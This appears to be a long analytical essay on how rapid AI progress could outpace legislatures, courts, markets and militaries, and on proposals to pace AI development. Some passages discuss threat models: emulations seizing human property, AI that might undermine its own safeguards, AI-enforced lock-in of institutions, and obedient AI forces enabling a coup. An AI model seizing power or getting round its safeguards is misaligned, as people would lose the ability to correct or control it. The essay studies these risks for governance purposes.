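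Caplan's other main objection concerns peace between humans and emulations. Hanson had said it was reasonable to hope that emulations would leave humans alone, much as workers today do not kill retirees and take their property. Caplan replied that a small risk in each generation of emulations would add up quickly in human time. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he put the chance per calendar year at around 40 per cent.

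If the chance of a seizure is 0.5 per cent in each generation, the chance of at least one in *n* generations is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 40 per cent after a hundred generations. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains a hundred generations only if each lasts ten subjective years.

| Length of a generation | Chance in one calendar year | Chance in two calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 39% | 63% |
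| 25 subjective years | 18% | 33% |
| 100 subjective years | 5% | 10% |

If generations are as long as ordinary human ones, Caplan's figure is about double what it should be for one calendar year and roughly right for two. He expected the risk per generation to rise as emulations developed an identity separate from humans. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but answered that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee and that he could say little about what would follow the era. Caplan asked directly whether the argument was wrong. Hanson largely accepts the point elsewhere, since *Human Legacies* names wars and revolutions among emulations as the main long-term risk to humans.

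Neither economist gives evidence for 0.5 per cent, and some dangers would not grow with subjective time. Emulations could plan a war a thousand times faster than people, but they could build weapons only as fast as the factories allowed. Risks that depend on arguments and alliances should grow with subjective time, while risks that depend on equipment should grow with calendar time or output.

Caplan thought people would choose the most docile and hard-working humans to copy, so he did not expect this conflict. Such emulations would pose no serious threat, but they would also behave very differently from those in the book. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that if creators copied robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson then asked him to check five random pages. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan judged 80 per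 cent of their content wrong, while Hanson calculated 63 per cent from the same list. Hanson replied that slavery had been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive.

### AI systems that are not copies of people

The argument about growth does not depend on emulations. Hanson thought an economy run by ordinary robots could also double about monthly, since factories could make robots as fast as they made machines. But the number of subjective years depends on how fast the workers think. At ten times human speed, as in the running example, a fast period of two calendar years contains only 20 subjective years, less than one human generation. At that speed, a thousand subjective years would take a century. Even the fastest service in the earlier comparison, at about 113 times human speed, would fit only about 226 subjective years into the same period.

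Hanson assumed that cost rises in proportion to speed, but at current prices cost rises faster than speed, which discourages very high speeds. An AI system also does not need to finish a career before its job changes, because a company can replace it with a newer model within months.

Subjective time means less for a system that keeps no continuous memory. A thousand AI systems that each work for one subjective year and then lose their memories do a thousand years of work in total, but none of them remembers a thousand years of history. Hanson describes similar short-lived emulations called "spurs", copies that often work for a subjective hour and end within a day. Spurs do most of the work in the society he describes, while longer-lived copies of the same person carry on that society's customs and loyalties. AI systems could pass on habits through shared notes, code and the text used to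 train later models, but they might not develop the kind of group identity Caplan feared.

The risks from AI systems could still accumulate with the number of tasks they complete. Suppose one million AI systems each complete 100 tasks a day, and each task has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a serious accident. In ten days they would complete a billion tasks, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one serious accident. This assumes that the chances are independent, but copies of one model may share a flaw and fail together.

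Human institutions may also suit such systems less well. Hanson argued that emulations would fit easily into existing jobs, firms and legal roles because they would think and behave like people. Other machines might gradually fill the same roles, but if their costs and abilities were very different, people would have reason to replace the old arrangements altogether. He thought the structure of today's largest software systems was the best available guide to a society run by such machines.

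## Judging which institutions could keep their present form

An institution roughly keeps its present form if the same kinds of people make its decisions, by much the same procedure and under much the same constraints. A court would keep its form if it replaced its paper files with a database, but not if software decided the cases or the losing side could no longer appeal. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) defines politics in similar terms, as who decides, who makes the rules and how a society selects these people.

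An institution's form can change even if its job titles stay the same. An official who signs 500 AI-written decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so in practice the AI system decides.

### From decision time to progress-years

The following procedure uses an institution's decision time to judge whether it could keep its present form:

1. List the institution's tasks separately, because one body may do some things in hours and others in decades.
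2. Estimate the decision time for each task, from the first sign of a development to the day a decision takes effect.
3. Multiply the decision time by the compression ratio of the field that the task concerns.
4. Look for a time when the institution coped with that much change between decisions.

The comparison in the last step can come from history because a progress-year in the reference period is the same as a calendar year. A law that worked well for 20 years of that period without amendment lasted through about 20 progress-years.

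Decision times are easy to underestimate because a decision may have no effect until somebody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a government that used software to detect tax fraud. The software flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

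The table applies the first three steps to several tasks.

| Task | Calendar time | At a ratio of 2 | At a ratio of 10 | At a ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report, New York | 72 hours | 6 progress-days | 30 progress-days | 90 progress-days |
| Incident report, California | 15 days | 30 progress-days | 150 progress-days | 450 progress-days |
| Statute (EU AI Act) | 3.3 years | 7 progress-years | 33 progress-years | 98 progress-years |
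| Election cycle | 4 years | 8 progress-years | 40 progress-years | 120 progress-years |
| Court case (Google v. Oracle) | 10.7 years | 21 progress-years | 107 progress-years | 320 progress-years |
| Clinical trials of a drug | 10 to 15 years | 20 to 30 progress-years | 100 to 150 progress-years | 300 to 450 progress-years |
| Treaty (Law of the Sea) | 21 years | 42 progress-years | 210 progress-years | 630 progress-years |

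The statute, the court case and the treaty are single examples, and the last two were unusually slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Oracle sued Google over the code in Android phones in August 2010, and the US Supreme Court decided the case in April 2021. States began negotiating the Law of the Sea Convention in December 1973, and it took effect in November 1994. Treaties can take effect much faster. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did so less than 16 months after states signed it, or 13 progress-years at a ratio of 10. The figure for clinical trials comes from Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, and is higher than the average of nearly 7.5 years that OpenAI gives.

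The drug figures at high ratios describe technology in general, but medicine itself could hardly advance 30 times as fast if every new treatment still spent a decade in trials. A regulator might therefore face few new medicines but many new ways to design, make and counterfeit them.

### How much change institutions have coped with

Two American laws are useful precedents. Congress passed the Communications Act in 1934 and did not overhaul it until 1996. Television, satellites and mobile phones arrived in between, but the Act set broad aims and left the details to a regulator, which could write new rules without waiting for Congress. A 1986 law on email aged worse. It let investigators read messages more than 180 days old without a warrant, at a time when few people stored messages with their provider for that long. By 2010 people kept years of correspondence online, and a federal appeals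 court held that investigators needed a warrant.

These examples suggest that a broad framework can last about 60 progress-years and a detailed rule fewer than 24. If a replacement takes 3.3 years, as the AI Act did, then at any ratio above about 7 a detailed rule would go out of date before legislators could replace it. For a broad framework, the same would happen above a ratio of about 19.

Suppose legislators start work on a replacement only after the old rule fails, and keep the draft up to date until it takes effect. At the ordinary pace, a detailed rule works for 24 years and is then out of date for the 3.3 years it takes to replace it. At a ratio of 10, it works for only 2.4 years but still takes 3.3 to replace, so the law is out of date more often than not. Keeping the draft up to date is also difficult. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through the negotiations on the AI Act, and the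 final text contains rules for general-purpose AI models that the original proposal lacked.

The procedure considers one decision at a time, so it leaves out workload. Suppose each progress-year raises three questions that need a new statute, and a legislature can pass six such statutes a year. The legislature just keeps up at a ratio of 2, but at a ratio of 10 it receives 30 questions a year and its backlog grows by 24 each year. Appointing more judges can reduce a court backlog, because most cases can be heard separately. A legislature has more trouble holding ten major debates at once, and a country has only one head of government.

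Elections show that an institution can survive a long gap between its slowest decisions. Because of the war, Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945. Parliament continued to pass laws, Winston Churchill replaced Neville Chamberlain as prime minister, and the country kept its form of government. But at a ratio of 10 progress-years per calendar year, a four-year term contains 40 progress-years. Parliament and the cabinet could still act between elections, though voters would be judging decisions about technologies that nobody had mentioned in the last campaign. Power would tend to move to those who can decide sooner, from voters to legislators and from legislators to ministers, agencies and companies.

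### What reporting deadlines can achieve

Lawmakers have already set short deadlines for some AI decisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours. Because these laws concern AI itself, the relevant multiplier is the compression ratio for AI. METR estimates this ratio at about 2 for Anthropic, which would make the New York deadline about six progress-days and the California deadline about a month.

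Reporting an incident is only an early step in responding to it. Suppose a developer takes 60 days to notice an incident and 15 to report it, and the state takes 180 days to investigate and act. The process takes 255 days, or about seven progress-years at a ratio of 10. Cutting the reporting deadline to three days would shorten it by less than 5 per cent. Faster detection and investigation would help much more, but a legislature cannot achieve either just by changing a deadline in a statute.

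### A century of technology and a short waking day

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the best-known argument that institutions would struggle. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they imagine a compressed century in which political events speed up along with inventions. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to persuade his captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year.

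If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, the same events would happen sooner and nothing else would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore consider uneven acceleration, in which technology moves ten times as fast but people do not speed up. They illustrate this with a century in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes.

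The same arithmetic applies to office hours. An official who works 2,000 hours a year has 2,000 hours for each progress-year at the ordinary pace, 200 at a ratio of 10 and 67 at a ratio of 30. The official must still spend some of those hours on pensions and roads, which need attention at any pace.

Time pressure can change decisions as well as delay them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers deliberated in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade, and many of them at first favoured an air strike. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different course, "filled with far more risks". If events had moved ten times as fast, they would have had about 14 hours.

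The comparison with Cuba is less convincing as a forecast, however, because research did not set the pace of the crisis. Soviet ships needed days to cross the Atlantic, and faster progress in chemistry or computing that year would not have brought them to Cuba sooner. A tenfold compression ratio shortens a crisis only once new weapons or communications have sped up the events in it. Cyberattacks and drone swarms might do that. But a dispute over a border or a fishing ground could still last as long as it does now.

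A faster pace also does not necessarily raise the total risk for a given amount of progress. Suppose a century's worth of technological progress brings ten nuclear close calls, each with a 1 per cent chance of war. The chance of at least one war is about 10 per cent, whether that progress takes a hundred years or ten. If haste doubles the chance of war in each close call, the total rises to about 18 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore depends on people making worse decisions under pressure, an effect that AI advisers might reduce.

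The waking-day comparison also assumes that the number of decisions an institution faces rises in proportion to research progress. Ten progress-years of pure mathematics might give a parliament almost nothing to decide, while a single new weapon could occupy it for months. More importantly, the comparison assumes that new technology reaches society as soon as researchers develop it.

### Why discoveries may outrun their effects

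The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products, and the slower changes in organisations and law that make full use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades even if its abilities improve quickly.

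Factories took about 40 years to make good use of electricity. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric generator and left everything else the same, which brought little benefit. The large gains came when they used portable electric power to rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line, which also required new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar reorganisation, and said in July 2026 that this had barely begun even in software engineering.

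Slow adoption can protect institutions in different ways. Suppose researchers make 100 progress-years of discoveries in ten calendar years, and each discovery affects society only as people adopt it.

| How discoveries reach society | Years until all have arrived | Fastest pace, in progress-years per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 10 |
| Each after a fixed delay of 20 years | 30 | 10 |
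| Each spread evenly over 40 years | 50 | 2.5 |

A fixed delay gives institutions 20 years of warning, but the century of change still arrives within a decade. If adoption is gradual, as it was with electricity, the pace never exceeds 2.5 progress-years per calendar year. An election cycle then spans at most 10 progress-years instead of 40. Britain went about 10 years between its general elections of 1935 and 1945. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest if people and organisations can absorb only a limited amount of change at once.

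Gradual adoption protects less against technologies that need few users. A hospital system may take decades to reorganise around AI, but a new biological weapon is dangerous once a single group can make it. AI research is another exception, because the software feedback loop can run inside a single company. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which research advances only through repeated feedback from real-world use.

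Slow adoption can also harm institutions, because they have to adopt new tools themselves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. Such an institution may keep its present form for a long time while serving people badly.

### Later replies and the evidence on adoption

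Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed recursive self-improvement. They replied that AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Narayanan made this condition explicit in a 2026 talk, defending the framework "unless and until" it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to design its own successor could arrive before most institutions are prepared for it.

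Another reply, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection has some merit. Electricity spread slowly because people had to reorganise factories around it, and an AI system that could manage the reorganisation might shorten that stage. Yascha Mounk suggested in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that a change on the scale of electricity is abnormal even if it takes decades. For institutions, the speed of the change matters more than whether it is called normal. Countries kept recognisable courts and parliaments through electrification, although many also had revolutions and wars in those years.

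Past forecasts give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. They note that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI's technical development were remarkably accurate, while his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded this. Evidently, a forecaster can predict what AI will be able to do without being able to predict how people will use it.

Figures from 2026 show that AI use was wide but shallow. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent. Mint's *Here’s how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* reports that AI is present throughout large companies,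 but that there has been no clear surge in productivity across the economy. It also cites a Wharton survey in which three-quarters of 801 executives reported positive returns on their AI spending. Many firms therefore find the technology useful before it changes how they work.

Reliability may explain part of the gap. Narayanan reports that AI agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and recovering from errors, rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. A company can safely use an agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks if it is the same 70 per cent every time, but it has much less use for one that may fail at any task without warning.

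The adoption figures mostly cover AI that helps people inside existing organisations, so they are weak evidence about a new company that uses AI for nearly all its work and has no old procedures to replace. Narayanan also argued in July that language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. AI's later results in mathematics weaken that claim, so the case for slow change now depends more on adoption than on limits to AI's creativity.

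### When survival means that nothing can change

An institution could also keep its form because AI prevents anyone from changing it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make this possible. Institutions drift today because leaders die, successors want different things and later generations reinterpret the founding documents. Digital systems could remove these sources of drift. An AI system need not age, exact copies can preserve its goals, and an institution could restart an earlier copy to ask how an old rule applies to a new case.

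Checking copies against each other makes accidental change very unlikely. If each of three copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, and the institution follows the majority, the chance that at least two are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. However, comparing the copies would not reveal a flaw that all three shared from the start, so the institution would preserve that flaw along with its intended goals.

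Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. Their argument shows that such stability may be technically possible, but not that anyone will create it. Developers would need to make AI systems reliably pursue chosen goals, and current methods are imperfect. Rival powers would also have to agree to the arrangement or lose the ability to resist it.

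This possibility exposes a weakness in the decision-time procedure. An AI court that applied fixed rules within seconds would face almost no progress between a complaint and its judgment, even at a ratio of 30. It would pass the test easily but leave people unable to correct a bad rule. Institutions can also keep their form for good reasons, as when a parliament debates a reform and rejects it. Judging a stable institution therefore requires asking whether its members could still change it if enough of them wanted to.

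### Legislatures, courts, markets and militaries

The three arguments lead to different expectations for particular institutions. The table extends their reasoning to cases that their proponents do not all discuss.

| Institution | If technology outpaces people | If adoption is gradual | If AI fixes institutions in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Laws arrive out of date and power moves to faster bodies | Legislators have decades to amend existing law | Elections may continue but cannot change the basic rules |
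| Courts | Judges rule on technologies that people no longer use | Precedent adapts case by case, with heavier caseloads | AI systems apply one interpretation indefinitely |
| Markets | Trading keeps pace but its regulation does not | Firms reorganise slowly and ownership changes gradually | Present owners or rules keep their position permanently |
| Militaries | Commanders have less time and buy obsolete weapons | New weapons spread as forces retrain | Loyal AI forces protect whoever controls them |

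Legislatures look the most exposed to a high ratio because bargaining and public debate take up much of their decision time. AI can already help write a bill, but drafting may be only a small part of the work. Narayanan makes a similar point about software, where writing code was perhaps a third of the job. By Amdahl's law, fully automating that third would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

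Voting could also become a problem for reasons unrelated to speed. In his project list for Forethought, Finnveden asks how a democracy could keep "one person, one vote" if creating a new person became as easy as copying software. If each AI researcher in the running example had a vote, the owner of the computers could gain a million votes by making a second set of copies. A country might avoid this by giving AI systems no votes, or a limited number for each original system, though the second option would require redefining the electorate.

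Courts could slow down while technology speeds up. Narayanan notes that AI has made it much easier to file lawsuits. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a year and has a backlog of 1,000, so a new case waits about a year. If filings rise to 1,500 a year and the court gains no judges, the backlog reaches 3,000 after four years and the wait reaches three years. At a ratio of 10 progress-years per calendar year, the wait would grow from 10 progress-years to 30. Courts can still keep their form longer than these delays suggest if judges apply old principles, such as negligence or breach of contract, to products that legislators didn't foresee.

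Markets have some of the shortest decision times, because traders can change a price within seconds of learning something new. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as a social technology describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as ways of reducing complicated facts to something people can act on. For example, a buyer can learn from the price that copper is scarce without knowing which mine has closed. The essay predicts that AI will reshape or partly replace these systems rather than dissolve them. But markets also depend on contracts, competition rules and bankruptcy courts, which work much more slowly. At a ratio of 10, a stock exchange could look unchanged even though one company had bought its rivals before a competition authority could finish its first investigation.

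Militaries make some decisions very quickly and others very slowly. An air-defence crew may have minutes to respond, but the United States chose the design for the F-35 fighter in 2001 and first declared it ready for combat in 2015. At a ratio of 10, those 14 years would contain 140 progress-years. Armed forces could buy simpler weapons in small batches, as some already do with drones, and still keep their ranks and chain of command.

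The greater threat to armies' present form would come from AI systems replacing the people who carry out orders. Finnveden observes that a leader who attempts a coup today depends on subordinates who may recognise what is happening and refuse. If AI systems controlled the weapons and had learned to obey one commander without question, that constraint would disappear. The army could keep its uniforms, oath and place in the constitution, but the country would have lost one of its main protections against a coup.

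## Slowing research or speeding up decisions

A parliament that takes two years to pass a law faces 20 progress-years of change at a ratio of 10. To cut that to four, governments could slow research until the ratio fell to 2, or the parliament could pass it in under five months. Smaller changes to both would also work, such as a ratio of 5 and a law passed in just under ten months.

### Agreeing on a maximum pace

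Lukas Finnveden's list of projects for Forethought includes three rules that countries could agree on before research speeds up. One is that the world should perhaps never let its economy or technology grow more than five times as fast as in 2023. The limit on output would be about 15 per cent a year, or a doubling every five years. Even Christiano's "slow takeoff", in which output doubles in four years, would exceed it. The limit on technology would be a compression ratio of 5, so a century of progress would take at least 20 years.

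Growth is hard to inspect because output figures appear months later and technology has no agreed unit. Inspectors would have to limit something they can count sooner, such as the chips that companies use for AI research. They would also have to keep lowering that limit, because better algorithms let the same chips do about three times as much work each year.

Finnveden also suggests that starting an intelligence explosion alone should count as a grave violation of international norms, whether a company or a country does it. A country could start one only if most other countries agreed or somebody else had already begun. Checking compliance would be harder than counting chips, since a software feedback loop can run on hardware a company already owns. Inspectors would need to know how much of the company's research was being done by AI systems and how fast its models were improving. The exception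 for when a rival has already begun is also dangerous, because a false report of a rival starting could lead every country to start.

The last proposal is a constitutional convention, which countries would call once AI reached a certain level. In a first round lasting one year, about 1,000 people would decide how to handle the rest of the intelligence explosion and what should follow it. They would use approval voting, in which each person can support several options. Seats would be proportional to population, so India and China would each have more than 170. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, would have about 40, which an American government seems unlikely to accept.

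A convention needs an agreed test for when to call it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that the trigger could be the point when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. The convention also needs inspectors to confirm that nobody races ahead during the talks. If research continued at a ratio of 10, technology would advance by ten progress-years during a first round of talks that lasted one year.

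Finnveden calls verification a big open problem. Engineers might design chips that cannot train AI, which inspectors could then ignore, or rivals might monitor each other's research closely enough to catch cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that Washington and Beijing lead an agreement to limit the size of training runs and restrict the riskiest research, while people keep the AI applications they already use. They make verification central because the two countries do not trust each other. Large training runs are relatively easy to find because they use many chips, but a few researchers with a new algorithm would be harder to detect.

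### Starting earlier to lower the peak

MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to slow an intelligence explosion. A country with a long lead could give up some of it to proceed more cautiously. Rules that make sense anyway, such as compulsory testing before release, would also slow development. Their most surprising option is to start the explosion sooner. If researchers improved algorithms faster now, AI could automate research while there were fewer chips and software was already closer to its limits. The feedback loop would then have less room to improve the software, and the change would spread over more years.

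Davidson and Houlden's model gives a rough idea of the benefit. In their central case, the first calendar year after automation contains about 4.4 years of AI progress. If developers had used up one of the 11 years of possible software progress before automation, the returns to research, *r*, would start at about 1.1 instead of 1.2, and the first year would contain about 3.5 years of progress.

That is a reduction of a fifth, and it leaves less time to prepare. The option was also more useful when MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed it in March 2025. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect full automation of AI research in 2027, so it can't be brought forward by much.

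### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's delay

AI companies began to call for a slower pace in 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to make AI systems safer.

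*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for a law. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But the law he proposes would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit independent evaluators, and it would let the government block dangerous training or releases. He also wants a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in this way.

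During the wait, researchers must use older models. Suppose new AI models would double the speed of research every three months. Researchers would work at about 90 per cent of the speed the newest models allowed if their models were 14 days out of date, and at about 57 per cent if they were 75 days out of date. If the doubling took only one month, the figures would be 73 and 18 per cent. These figures overstate the losses, because the wait would itself lengthen the doubling time. Even so, a wait of fixed length slows research more when AI is improving faster.

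Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout the takeoff, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The later milestone is delayed more because AI goes through more rounds of improvement before reaching it. The longer estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A law that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities would give companies a reason to advance in steps too small to count.

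Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

In the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because the company's staff can keep finding better algorithms and improving existing models during the delay, and the run that begins in January can use what they learn.

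Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible, since six weeks may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also excludes what the reassigned employees achieve. If they prevent the theft of a model, for example, the delay will have been worth more than two or three days.

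### Why the date of a halt matters

A one-month halt to all research would delay two progress-months at a ratio of 2, close to what METR measured for AI progress at Anthropic, and ten at a ratio of 10. In both cases, later discoveries would come one calendar month later, but that extra month helps an institution more when the pace is high. The halt would lengthen the time the next progress-year takes from six months to seven at a ratio of 2, and would nearly double it from about five weeks at a ratio of 10.

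A halt has less effect if rivals carry on. Suppose the organisations that halt do half of all research. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value for crowding, research continues at 59 per cent of its former pace, because losing half the researchers also removes some duplicated work. The halt then holds back only 0.8 progress-months at a ratio of 2 and about four at a ratio of 10.

Carl Shulman argues in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that any willingness to pause AI development would do more good if saved for later. Once AI might be able to undermine its own safeguards, six months to make it safe instead of two could make an enormous difference. AI's spectacular abilities would also build political support for strict measures. He fears that an early voluntary pause could use up the opportunity for a later one.

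Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slower progress, so a short halt at the last moment would not be enough. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-Chinese pause of a couple of years, during which existing AI could still support rapid economic growth.

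Research could speed up sharply after a long pause. If the hardware available for running AI kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would resume research after two years with about six times as much computing power. The agreement to pause would therefore have to cover chips as well as research.

Even a late halt needs early preparation, because legislators could take years to authorise it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for the means to control the pace of AI development. Zvi supports the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that companies and governments won't be able to coordinate well unless they prepare in advance.

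### Regulatory capture, weak audits and foreign rivals

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs but firms making many small custom models cannot, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). If risk assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, and all of it at a start-up with $20 million.

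This objection applies more to the audits than to the waiting period, which concerns only frontier models much more capable than earlier ones. Lawmakers could exempt small developers from the audits too, but that would leave a gap, because users can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

Other critics think the plan would restrain large companies too little. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's concern did not extend to delaying Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei had compared independent evaluators to bank examiners, but Karpf answers that examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that evaluators such as METR still depend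 on the companies for access.

Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but expects that an unwilling company could technically comply while revealing little. Evaluators have also had less access than employees because companies want to protect their trade secrets. A waiting period would be especially hard for outsiders to police, since an inspector would need records of which model had helped with which piece of research.

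A country that slows down alone could also lose its lead to another. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but VandeHei and Allen report that no new law had followed by December.

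If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and learn from published research. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power to shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. A lead of about half a year could therefore allow a wait of 60 to 90 days, but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

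### AI in the offices that make decisions

A government can speed up its own decisions without a rival's consent. Shulman points out that officials, journalists, politicians and their advisers do mostly cognitive work, which is the kind AI changes most. AI could read reports, forecast a policy's results, compare draft laws and find where an order has stalled. It could also give expert advice on questions that people now treat as matters of judgement, such as what a foreign leader intends.

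Shulman uses COVID-19 to show how AI could shorten each stage of a decision. Better monitoring would have identified the virus sooner, and China's leaders could have used AI to learn what was happening when local officials had reason to play it down. In the United States, the CDC, the public health agency, prevented other laboratories from testing while its own test was faulty. An AI adviser that the president trusted could have explained the harm and pressed for a change. Later, AI could have found the delays in vaccine trials, such as the three days lost when a committee broke for the weekend before making a decision.

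Public advice could also change what officials dare to do. A minister who pays for a vaccine before tests are complete risks blame if it fails. If everyone could see that a trusted AI had recommended the purchase, refusing would become the riskier choice. Shulman puts the damage from the pandemic at more than $10 trillion, so saving even a little time would have been valuable.

The example benefits from hindsight, since we now know which threat was real and which vaccines worked. An adviser in 2019 would have had to rank a pandemic against many dangers that never arrived. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge, and that an opposition party could ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman replied that if even 5 per cent of voters took honest AI assessments seriously, they could punish such tactics at the polls, though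 nobody has tested whether they would.

AI speeds up a decision only where analysis causes the delay. Suppose a law takes six months of research and drafting and 18 months of bargaining, hearings and votes. If AI cuts the research and drafting to a few days, the law still takes about 18 months instead of 24. The table combines this saving with a slower pace of research.

| Time to pass a law | Progress-years at a ratio of 10 | At a ratio of 5 | At a ratio of 2 |
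|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 18 months, with AI research and drafting | 15 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 6 months, with bargaining and debate cut by two-thirds | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Shulman suggests holding elections more often if technology speeds up tenfold or a hundredfold. At a ratio of 10, elections every six months would be five progress-years apart, instead of 40 with four-year terms. The United States would probably need a constitutional amendment to hold elections this often, while the British Parliament could change its timetable by ordinary law. Frequent elections would also leave politicians less time to govern between campaigns.

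MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best publicly available models. Departments could also make more ordinary preparations before the fast period begins, such as changing their purchasing rules, arranging secure access and training staff. At a ratio of 10, three months spent on procurement would leave officials without these models for 2.5 progress-years.

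### Problems that can wait for better AI

If AI will soon give excellent advice, governments might wait for that advice before dealing with most problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, but not for those that will arise before the advice is available or those where the chance to act will have passed by then.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Yes | Later AI would quickly overtake the work |
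| Controlling advanced nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late in the fast period |
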